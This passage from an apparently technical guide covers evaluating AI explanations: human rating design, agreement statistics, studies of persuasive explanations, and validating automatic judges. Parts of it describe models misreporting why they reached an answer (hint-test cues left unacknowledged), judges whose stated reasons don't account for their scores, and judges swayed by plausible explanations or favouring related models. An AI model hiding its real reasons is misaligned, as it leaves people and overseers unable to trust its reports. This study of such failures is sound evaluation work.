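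Specialists can also reject explanations that do well on automatic tests. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used two methods to extract the passages that led a classifier to predict human rights violations. A legal expert judged whether the passages from each case supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish it. The passages met neither criterion in nine of ten cases with one method and seven of ten with the other. Many were meaningless fragments, such as "stated that, based".

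Only one expert judged these passages, and the disagreement in the title is between that expert and the methods. The expert's verdicts don't show that the passages were unfaithful. The method that failed seven cases had scored best on the study's two main measures of faithfulness, so the classifier may have relied on text that makes no sense to a lawyer.

### What the raters see

People rating plausibility should see the message, the model's answer and the explanation, laid out as a user would see them. They shouldn't know which system wrote the explanation or whether it is meant to mislead.

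People who rate plausibility also shouldn't know the *correct* answer. A rater who knows that the message is a scam will find B unconvincing for a reason that the customer doesn't have. People who rate appropriateness do need the correct answer, because good advice depends on whether the message really is a scam. The ratings are therefore collected in two stages, as in the human protocol for support. Customers first rate plausibility without the correct answer. Fraud advisers, or the same customers at the end of the study, then see the correct answer and rate appropriateness.

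The instructions should also cover what raters may look up. Namazov and colleagues told raters to take the highlighted text at face value, but allowed them to check the surrounding text to see, for example, what a pronoun referred to. For the bank message, raters judging plausibility shouldn't search the web, because the aim is to record the impression the explanation makes by itself.

### Anchors and the pilot

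A scale needs a description of what its points mean, known as anchors. Examples help, but they should come from messages that are not in the study. Suppose a different message tells the reader that a courier is holding a parcel until they pay a small fee today. The anchors for plausibility could be:

- *1, not convincing:* "This is a scam because it mentions a parcel."
- *3, partly convincing:* "This is a scam because it asks for money."
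- *5, fully convincing:* "This is a scam because it demands a fee today, and the link doesn't lead to the courier's website."

In these examples, the more convincing explanations also refer to more of the message, so raters could conclude that plausibility and grounding are the same thing. The training should include examples that score high on one and low on the other. For instance, "This is a scam because real couriers never use the words 'parcel', 'fee' or 'today'" is well grounded but unconvincing. "Criminals often invent small charges to get people's card details" is convincing but refers to hardly anything specific in the message.

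A pilot study shows whether people understand the questions. Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts label three cases independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. The experts repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three new cases. Much of the discussion was about what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion.

A pilot can also help researchers choose the items and the number of raters. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 32 factual questions on 50 people. They kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly, so that participants in the main study would have a reason to read the model's response. They also used pilot data to calculate that they needed at least 300 participants.

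### Assigning the explanations and collecting the ratings

Each rater should see only one version of each message, so that comparing the two doesn't reveal which is B. An evaluator can divide the raters into two groups. One group sees the A version of odd-numbered messages and the B version of even-numbered ones, and the other group sees the reverse. Every message then has ratings of both versions, and every rater sees both kinds of explanation. Each rater should see the messages in a separate random order.

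Evaluators also have to decide whether one person should rate all four properties. If one person does, their general impression may influence every score, which is called a halo effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested for this by showing annotators responses that a model had written to a different request. Annotators marked these responses down for factual errors and contradictions, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a response less factual or more contradictory. Similarly, a rater who dislikes B's conclusion may give B a low score for clarity.

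Asking raters about each criterion separately reduces the halo effect, in which their opinion on one criterion influences their scores on the others. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared crowd workers who scored several criteria together with workers who scored them one at a time. Scores varied less across criteria when workers scored them together, as a halo effect would produce.

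Using separate raters for each property costs more because it requires more reading. With 100 explanations, four properties and five raters for each, the evaluator needs 2,000 scores either way. That takes 500 readings if each rater scores all four properties, but 2,000 if each property has its own raters. A reasonable compromise is to use separate raters only for plausibility and perceived grounding, which are easy to confuse. If that is still too expensive, the same raters can score one property for the whole batch before starting on the next.

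The evaluator should decide whose ratings to exclude before collecting the data. Kim and colleagues excluded 12 of 320 participants for finishing in under five minutes, failing an attention check or giving an off-topic written answer. The evaluator should never exclude people for disagreeing with the majority, because that would make agreement look higher than it is.

### Cohen's kappa and agreement on rejections

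Percentage agreement can be misleading when raters accept nearly everything. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 explanations is acceptable:

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 accepts** | 90 | 4 |
| **Rater 1 rejects** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 explanations. But each of them accepts 94%, so they would often agree even if they made their decisions at random. The agreement expected by chance is

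$$p_e = 0.94 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.06 \approx 0.887$$

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The same 92% agreement can produce a very different kappa. If the raters had both accepted 46 explanations, both rejected another 46, and each accepted 4 that the other rejected, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. A low kappa may therefore reflect a shortage of bad explanations in the sample as well as poor judgement.

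Class-specific agreement shows where the problem lies. For rejections, it is

$$\frac{2 \times \text{explanations both reject}}{\text{rejections by rater 1} + \text{rejections by rater 2}} = \frac{2 \times 2}{6 + 6} \approx 0.33$$

For acceptances, the same formula gives $180/188 \approx 0.96$. When one of these raters rejects an explanation, the other agrees only a third of the time. This disagreement matters a great deal if the study is meant to find bad explanations, but it can't be seen from the 92% alone.

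The evaluator should report the table along with all these figures. Only ten explanations received any rejection, so the 0.33 is very uncertain. Adding explanations that are likely to be bad would improve the estimate, but the share of rejections would no longer represent ordinary output. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. When Namazov and colleagues compared the legal expert with a language model on 30 sets of passages, one kappa of 0.40 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

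Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. For a five-point scale, a weighted kappa or the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha is better, because both give larger disagreements more weight.

### Rater error and legitimate difference

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that some raters are wrong, because a question like "How convincing do you find it?" may not have a correct answer, unlike "Does the explanation mention the word 'suspended'?" It helps to ask raters for a brief reason on at least some items and to repeat a few items. Someone who gives very different ratings the second time is probably guessing. A stable rating with a reason that fits the question is more likely to be a real opinion.

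| Example | Likely cause | What to do and report |
|---|---|---|
| A rater gives B a 1 for grounding "because the message is obviously a scam". | Error: the rater has answered a different question. | Apply the exclusion rule set in advance, and report the results with and without the excluded ratings. |
| A fraud analyst gives A a 5 for appropriateness, and a customer gives it a 3 because it doesn't say what to do. | Legitimate difference | Report each group's average and spread, and the reasons. |
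| Half the raters take "serve that purpose" to mean "be polite". | A badly worded question | Reword the question, collect new ratings and report the change. |

When raters correct their errors in a discussion, the evaluator should report their agreement beforehand, because it shows how hard the task was. Namazov and colleagues also asked raters whether their confidence in each verdict was low, medium or high, which helps distinguish a firm disagreement from a difference between hesitant guesses.

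Averages and majority votes shouldn't hide legitimate differences between raters. An average plausibility of 3 could mean that all the customers found B somewhat plausible, or that half fully believed it and half rejected it. The second case is much more worrying for a bank. Even experts can want different things from an explanation. In Di Bonaventura and colleagues' study, 73% wanted explanations to be coherent with human reasoning, while 20% wanted coherence with the model's reasoning. The two groups could rate the same text differently without either making a mistake.

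### Analysing repeated ratings

If 30 people rate 10 explanations each, the 300 ratings are not independent, because some people rate everything generously and some messages are easier to explain than others. Suppose each person sees only one of the two kinds of explanation being compared, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 ratings then give only about as much information for the comparison as $300 / (1 + 9 \times 0.3) \approx 81$ independent ones.

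Feustel and colleagues compared around 125 expert ratings of each kind of explanation as if they were independent, although the ratings came from only nine people. This makes their p-values less reliable than they look.

A mixed-effects model deals with the problem by estimating the habits of each rater and the features of each item. For rater $i$ and message $j$:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

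Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the rater saw version B and 0 if they saw version A, $u_i$ is how generous the rater is, $v_j$ is how highly people rate explanations of that message in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains. The evaluator should report $\beta_1$, the average difference between the versions, with a confidence interval. Kim and colleagues used a model of this kind, with a term for each participant and each question. If B fools some raters and not others, the model should also let the difference vary by rater. An ordinal model is safer for five-point scales, because the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

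### Whether convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

A high plausibility rating may be harmless if people still reject wrong answers. To find out, the evaluator has to include wrong answers in the study and record what people decide.

Kim and colleagues did this in their main experiment, which they preregistered by fixing the analysis before seeing the data. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a supposed AI system, half of whose responses were wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most participants couldn't solve. Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

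| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
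| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, whether or not the explanations came with sources. Acceptance rates were already high because people tend to get these questions wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so these ratings could not be used to tell which answers to reject. However, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

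Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only weakly. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four judgements in 100, which could easily be chance, and the written reasoning didn't raise it at all. People accepted wrong answers less often when they saw arguments on both sides, which is promising, but each group had 25 people, so the result needs repeating.

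Their measure of "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% in the group that saw the one-sided argument. This share can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they accept proportionally more right ones. Evaluators should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

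Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for only 56.5% of the reasoning that the answering model had produced. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that such questions measure plausibility.

Persuasive explanations don't always influence people more than neutral ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions about strangers' incomes or students' grades. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often but didn't make their decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less effect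 than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Explanations can also help people catch mistakes. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was wrong on four questions in ten. People who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw explanations by a language model corrected 47.5% and agreed with more of the AI's right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%). Explanations brought no such benefit on visual puzzles, probably because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. Each group had only 20 people, but the improvement on the logic questions was large.

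Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect on the task that the explanations are for. For the bank message, an evaluator could show people a mix of scam and genuine messages, including some the model has misclassified, and ask whether they would update their details. Participants shouldn't learn the correct answers during the test if real customers wouldn't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an AI adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people 21% of the time if they had received feedback after each conversation and 48% of the time if they hadn't.

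## Choosing and checking an automatic judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually leave most of the scoring to an automatic judge, either a small model trained for the task or a large language model given written instructions. The scores then depend on the judge as well as the explanations, and the choice of judge can change which system looks best.

### How verifiers disagree about support

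Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on cited answers to scientific questions. Most of the researchers work at a company, BioNexus. The verifiers flagged between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported. That range is partly due to differences between the systems that wrote the answers, but three of the verifiers also checked the same 300 citations and flagged 4%, 7% and 18% of them.

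To see what kinds of mistakes the verifiers make, Goo and colleagues tested them on 208 gold-labeled pairs, each made up of a scientific claim and a passage. In the table, recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts (not the citation recall described earlier), and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
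| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research agent | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Ragas | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The strict verifiers reject most of the claims that people consider supported, so when one of them reports a high unsupported rate, most of the claims it flagged may be false alarms. Three of the verifiers also output a continuous score, and these scores separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. Those three differ mainly in the threshold they use to count a claim as supported.

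The error rates in the table don't necessarily hold for other texts. DeBERTa rejected 75% of the supported claims in this test. At that rate it would have flagged most of the 300 citations, but it flagged only 18%. Evaluators therefore need gold labels for the kind of text they want to score.

The verifiers agreed well on which citations were supported (0.90 to 0.96 on the class-specific measure) but poorly on which to flag (0.27 to 0.30). The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 of the 300 citations, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o had only 5 flags in common, which gives

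$$\frac{2 \times 5}{13 + 20} \approx 0.30$$

DeBERTa and AttrScore agreed about as little, but mostly because DeBERTa is stricter. It flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, along with 44 others. All these figures rest on few flags, and the 95% confidence interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50. Automatic judges have similar problems outside citation checking. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that the metrics were inconsistent with each other and often misjudged how accurate a system was.

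### Similar F1 scores, opposite errors

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) tested eight language models as judges of citations. They planted factual errors and unsuitable sources in a long report on 25 topics, which contained 624 statement-citation pairs. For each pair, every judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the statement.

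One planted error is the statement that the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, is a *finite* sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers the subject, but it doesn't support the statement because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

Models often confuse relevance with support. Six models judged every pair, and a person reviewed their verdicts to produce the gold labels. The models disagreed on 263 relevance decisions but only 115 support decisions, and the relevance disagreements most often involved sources that were on topic but contradicted the statement. One cause was the prompt's instruction to consider whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims". A relevance prompt should cover only whether the source is on the same subject as the statement.

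Two of the judges had almost identical F1 scores on support but made opposite errors. The counts below follow from the rates Leung and colleagues report.

| Judge | F1 | Supported statements rejected (of 115) | Unsupported statements accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 52 | 10 |

Two judges with similar F1 scores can give very different estimates of how often sources support statements. GPT-5.4-mini judged 26% of the statements to be supported and Gemini judged 12%, while the figure from the gold labels was 18%.

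Leung and colleagues also conclude that evaluators don't need an expensive judge, because the cost per decision varied 49-fold and didn't predict accuracy. This is encouraging, but all the pairs came from one document. The top scorers, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were also among the six models that helped to produce the gold labels, which may have favoured them. The judges' confidence intervals on support all overlap, but the judges could still differ in accuracy. Because they judged the same pairs, comparing their errors directly would be a more sensitive test.

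### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

Automatic judges of faithfulness can disagree because they measure different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases in his hint tests where a cue had changed a model's answer. Each was meant to detect whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue.

| Classifier | How it decides | Cases acknowledged |
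|---|---|---|
| Word search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Runs the word search, then takes a majority vote of three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the cue was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The first figure is uncertain because the word-search rates Young gives for each kind of cue average about 82%. The other two figures match their breakdowns.

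A word search counts any *mention* of the cue, while Sonnet judges whether the answer *depends* on it. Their results differ, for example, when a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis also leads to B.

The pipeline and Sonnet differed most on the professor cue, where the pipeline found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%, a gap of 43.4 percentage points. Only the pipeline found one in 883 of those cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. The gap was 2.9 points when the cue was the answer that an automatic grader expected, perhaps because models seldom mention a grader's expectations without also using them as a reason.

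The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%).

These results suggest that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different questions. Young draws a broader conclusion, that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model, but each question could still have a stable answer, and an evaluator can report both rates. Dependence is closer to faithfulness as this report defines it. The cue had changed the answer in all of these cases, so a model that claimed to have reached the answer independently was probably misreporting its reasons.

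It's less clear how well Sonnet measures dependence, because nobody compared its verdicts with human labels. In one example, the cue was an answer hidden in data attached to the question, and the model wrote that its choice fitted "the expected format". Sonnet counted this as an acknowledgement, but a reader probably wouldn't guess from that phrase that the model had seen the answer.

### Judges that plausible explanations sway

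A judge meant to check one property can respond to another. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to decide whether answers to questions about images were correct. They varied the explanation accompanying each answer and kept the image, question and answer the same.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
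|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Overall accuracy barely reflects this. It fell by less than two points, from 58.3%, because the extra correct answers the judges accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones.

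Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability from its leniency. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers rejected, $R_c$ the share of correct answers rejected, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c) \qquad c = \frac{z(R_w) + z(R_c)}{2}$$

A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. In the table's averages, a plain justification lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61. It makes the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they tell the answers apart.

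The effect seems to come from the explanations' claims about the answer. Generic text that would fit any question made the judges slightly stricter. Explanations with added persuasive techniques, such as flattery or threats, influenced the judges no more than plain justifications did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, while the open models rejected fewer, with their rate falling by about 20 points on average. Cai and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting available, so judges with higher settings may be misled less often. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model. If an evaluator only wants to know whether the answer is correct, the simplest protection is to hide the explanation from the judge.

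Judges may also be more generous than people when they rate the explanations themselves. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had 12 people, most of them computer science students, and three language models judge 24 explanations of why a program had failed.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models (average) | Agreement between models and people |
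|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests a useful next step | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% |

The models were much more lenient about clarity and brevity. One of the three, gpt-5-mini, was slightly stricter than people about identifying the problem (87%).

Porbeck and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the models can reliably stand in for people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, at least matching the models' average on each. Evaluators should always compare a judge with one that passes everything, or report Cohen's kappa.

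Automatic judges aren't always lenient, though. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the diluting scam explanations from An and colleagues as much less helpful than people did. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of a judge's bias for each task.

### Whether a judge's reasons account for its score

Many judges write a justification along with their score. Like any self-explanation, the justification can be unfaithful, so a score may be untrustworthy even when its justification is sensible.

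One check is to run a hint test on the judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a version in which the judge compares two responses, one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model. The evaluator swaps the labels and records two figures:

- the *verdict shift rate*, which is how often the verdict changes;
- the *cue acknowledgement rate*, which is how often the judge's reasons mention the labels.

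A high shift rate with a low acknowledgement rate means the labels influence the judge without appearing in its reasons. A low shift rate shows only that the judge is robust to this cue, as in other hint tests, although the paper also treats it as a sign of faithfulness.

In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested judges that listed the errors in a text, rated the severity of each and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. They edited these reasons and had the judges produce the score again. Adding a critical error that supposedly ruined the whole text changed the score in only 19% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Raising every severity rating by one point changed it in 13% to 34% of cases. Rewording the error descriptions to sound more or less serious often had a larger effect than changing the severity ratings.

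Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the judges' explanations have limited faithfulness, but some scores may have stayed the same for other reasons. The judge could still see the text, so it may have been right to ignore a critical error that wasn't in it. Small changes in severity may also not be enough to change a score on a five-point scale. Deleting errors that the judge itself had found is a fairer test, but deleting all but one changed only 32% to 37% of scores in the results shown for one of the models. The three models tested are now old.

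A program can instead calculate the score from the listed errors, for example by adding up penalties. Terentowicz and colleagues note that an existing metric built this way agrees less well with human ratings, so the evaluator has to decide whether that agreement matters more than having a score fully determined by the listed errors.

A judge can give reasons that fit its verdict and still be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Judges often wrote reasons that supported their verdict when people preferred the other response, and asking for reasons didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to people's. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Both findings can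 hold, because reasoning can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

### Validating a judge

The first step is to collect gold labels for the texts the judge will score, or for very similar ones. The earlier advice on human ratings applies here, and the labelers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.

The sample should include hard negatives, which are bad items that look good. A judge that can reject a citation to an unrelated page may still accept one to a page that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim.

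| Property | Easy negative | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Support | "The bank never asks for updates by message", citing a page on choosing a PIN | "The bank will ask you to update your details by message", citing the help page |
| Semantic alignment | An explanation of a different message | Explanation B |
| Faithfulness | Reasoning that omits the security team's note, which changed the answer | Reasoning that mentions the note but claims not to have relied on it |

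The evaluator then reports both types of error, as recall and specificity or as counts. These figures can also correct an overall rate. If a verifier flags a share $f$ of the citations, an estimate of the share that is truly unsupported is

$$\frac{f - (1 - \text{recall})}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a verifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 17% of the citations. The corrected estimate is $(0.17 - 0.10)/0.70 = 0.10$, so the uncorrected figure is 70% too high. The correction works only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on the new texts. The estimate also becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do for DeBERTa in the first table.

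A second judge is also worth running, preferably one from a different company and not from the family of models that wrote the explanations. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, and in nine of them the judge preferred the related model's responses. If the second judge reverses the ranking of the systems, the evaluator should report both rankings.

Agreement between judges can't replace gold labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but the judge closest to the human ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with it. Taking a vote also doesn't remove errors that the judges share. In the *PRIMEAPE* study, the best single judge scored 49.4 for agreement with people (an F1 averaged over the possible verdicts), while a vote of the top five scored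 48.9.

The evaluator should publish the full prompt, the exact model version, the passing threshold and the text that the judge saw. Goo and colleagues tried two prompts with AttrScore on 802 new pairs. One prompt gave a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48, and the other gave a recall of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.72. Two teams could therefore name the same verifier and get noticeably different results because they used different prompts.

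### What the judge needs to see

Even a very capable judge can't detect a conflict with a document it hasn't been given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted to know how much people usually pay to build an upper storey onto their home. The reply was that the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in the first one.

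Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges on labelled claims, with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

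Giving a judge more material can worsen its judgments. On news summaries, giving judges the source article improved their precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

The judge may not need the whole source. Using only the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the recall, but this depends on selecting the right text. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting every passage off at a fixed length makes the unsupported rate several times too high. Checks of semantic alignment still need the whole source.

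The prompt for an automatic judge of faithfulness should state what the cue was and that it changed the answer. When the judge is rating plausibility, it shouldn't be shown the correct answer, and neither should a human rater.

### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

To limit how many unsupported citations a verifier misses, Goo and colleagues apply split conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to determine when to flag a citation. The verifier must output a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the statement.

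1. Collect $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose $\alpha$, the share of unsupported citations that the verifier may miss.
3. Calculate $k$, rounding up, and use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

4. Flag every new citation whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine unsupported citations score 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.58, and the evaluator is willing to miss 20% of them. Then $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.41.

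This works because the score of a new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of ten places among the nine existing scores. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest existing score, so the rule has at least an 80% chance of catching the citation. This holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but a poor verifier leads to a higher threshold, so the rule flags more good citations.

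Stricter targets need more labeled examples. Catching 95% would take at least 19, because with only nine, $k$ would have to be 10 and there is no tenth score. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a lower catch rate.

The new citations must also resemble the ones used for calibration. Goo and colleagues made their unsupported examples by pairing statements with other passages from the same research paper. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. The researchers then applied the thresholds to 71 scientific claims that people had labelled unsupported. Each claim came with a passage that was about the right subject but contradicted it, and the average score was 0.50.

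| Target | Threshold | Caught among the easy examples | Caught among the harder examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

With a target of 90%, the rule missed nearly two-thirds of the harder errors because they scored above its threshold of 0.42. Catching 90% of them meant raising the threshold to 0.83, which left a person to review about 46% of the citations in the systems' answers. A better verifier would therefore help more than further calibration. Goo and colleagues chose the harder errors to be especially difficult, and they expect real errors to fall somewhere between the two sets.

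They recommend recalibrating on at least 200 flagged citations from the system under evaluation. This would bias the threshold, because the sample would leave out unsupported citations that the verifier misses by scoring them highly. A random sample avoids this bias but requires more labelling. Only unsupported citations count towards $n$, so if 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 1,000 to find 50.

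## Testing whether each score measures a separate property

Comparing a judge's scores with gold labels measures how often the judge is wrong about one property, but not whether its scores for two properties reflect the same opinion. Because of the halo effect, an evaluator may report a judge's single opinion of an explanation as two results, one for support and one for plausibility.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set two requirements for psychological tests. Scores for the same property should agree when different methods produce them (convergent validity). Scores for different properties should be able to differ, even when one method produces both (discriminant validity).

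### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To check both requirements, the evaluator must score at least two properties, using at least two methods. Suppose people and an automatic judge both score the same explanations for support and plausibility. The correlations below are invented.

| | People: support | People: plausibility | Judge: support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: plausibility | 0.35 | | |
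| Judge: support | **0.45** | 0.38 | |
| Judge: plausibility | 0.36 | **0.42** | 0.80 |

The bold figures compare people's scores with the judge's for the same property, so they should be the highest in the table. But the judge's support scores are much closer to its own plausibility scores (0.80) than to people's support scores (0.45), so both of the judge's scores may reflect the same general impression.

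Another possible reason for this pattern is that well-supported explanations really are more convincing. If so, people's scores for the two properties should also be closely related, but their correlation is only 0.35.

The other is that people's ratings are noisy, which lowers every correlation that involves them. To correct for this, the evaluator needs each method's reliability, which is how well its scores would correlate with a second set of scores from the same method. If the reliability is 0.60 for people and 0.90 for the judge, the corrected correlation for support is

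$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.61$$

This is still well below 0.80. Marsh et al. extend the original framework with latent correlations, which also allow for measurement error.

The sample has to include explanations that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as explanation B, which cites the right words but misinterprets them. Without such cases, even a perfect judge's scores could rise and fall together, as if they all measured one overall impression.

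Human scores can fail this check too. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely a rater's scores on four criteria matched each other. The average was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the value for experts. Crowd workers, by contrast, gave nearly the same score on all four criteria. An evaluator who used the crowd workers' scores as gold labels might therefore penalize a judge for distinguishing between the criteria.

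But a low alpha doesn't always mean that the scores measure separate properties. Random scores would also produce a low alpha. So would a judge that always rated clarity two points above support, even though the two scores would rise and fall together. Each score also has to agree with another rater's scores for the same property.

The properties are also likely to be related, because a text that is good in one respect is often good in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which studies essay scoring, therefore compares the halo effect in automatic judges with that in trained human raters.

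### Changing one thing at a time

Making one change to an explanation and seeing which scores change is a more direct test than correlating the scores. A correlation can show that two scores rise and fall together, but not why.
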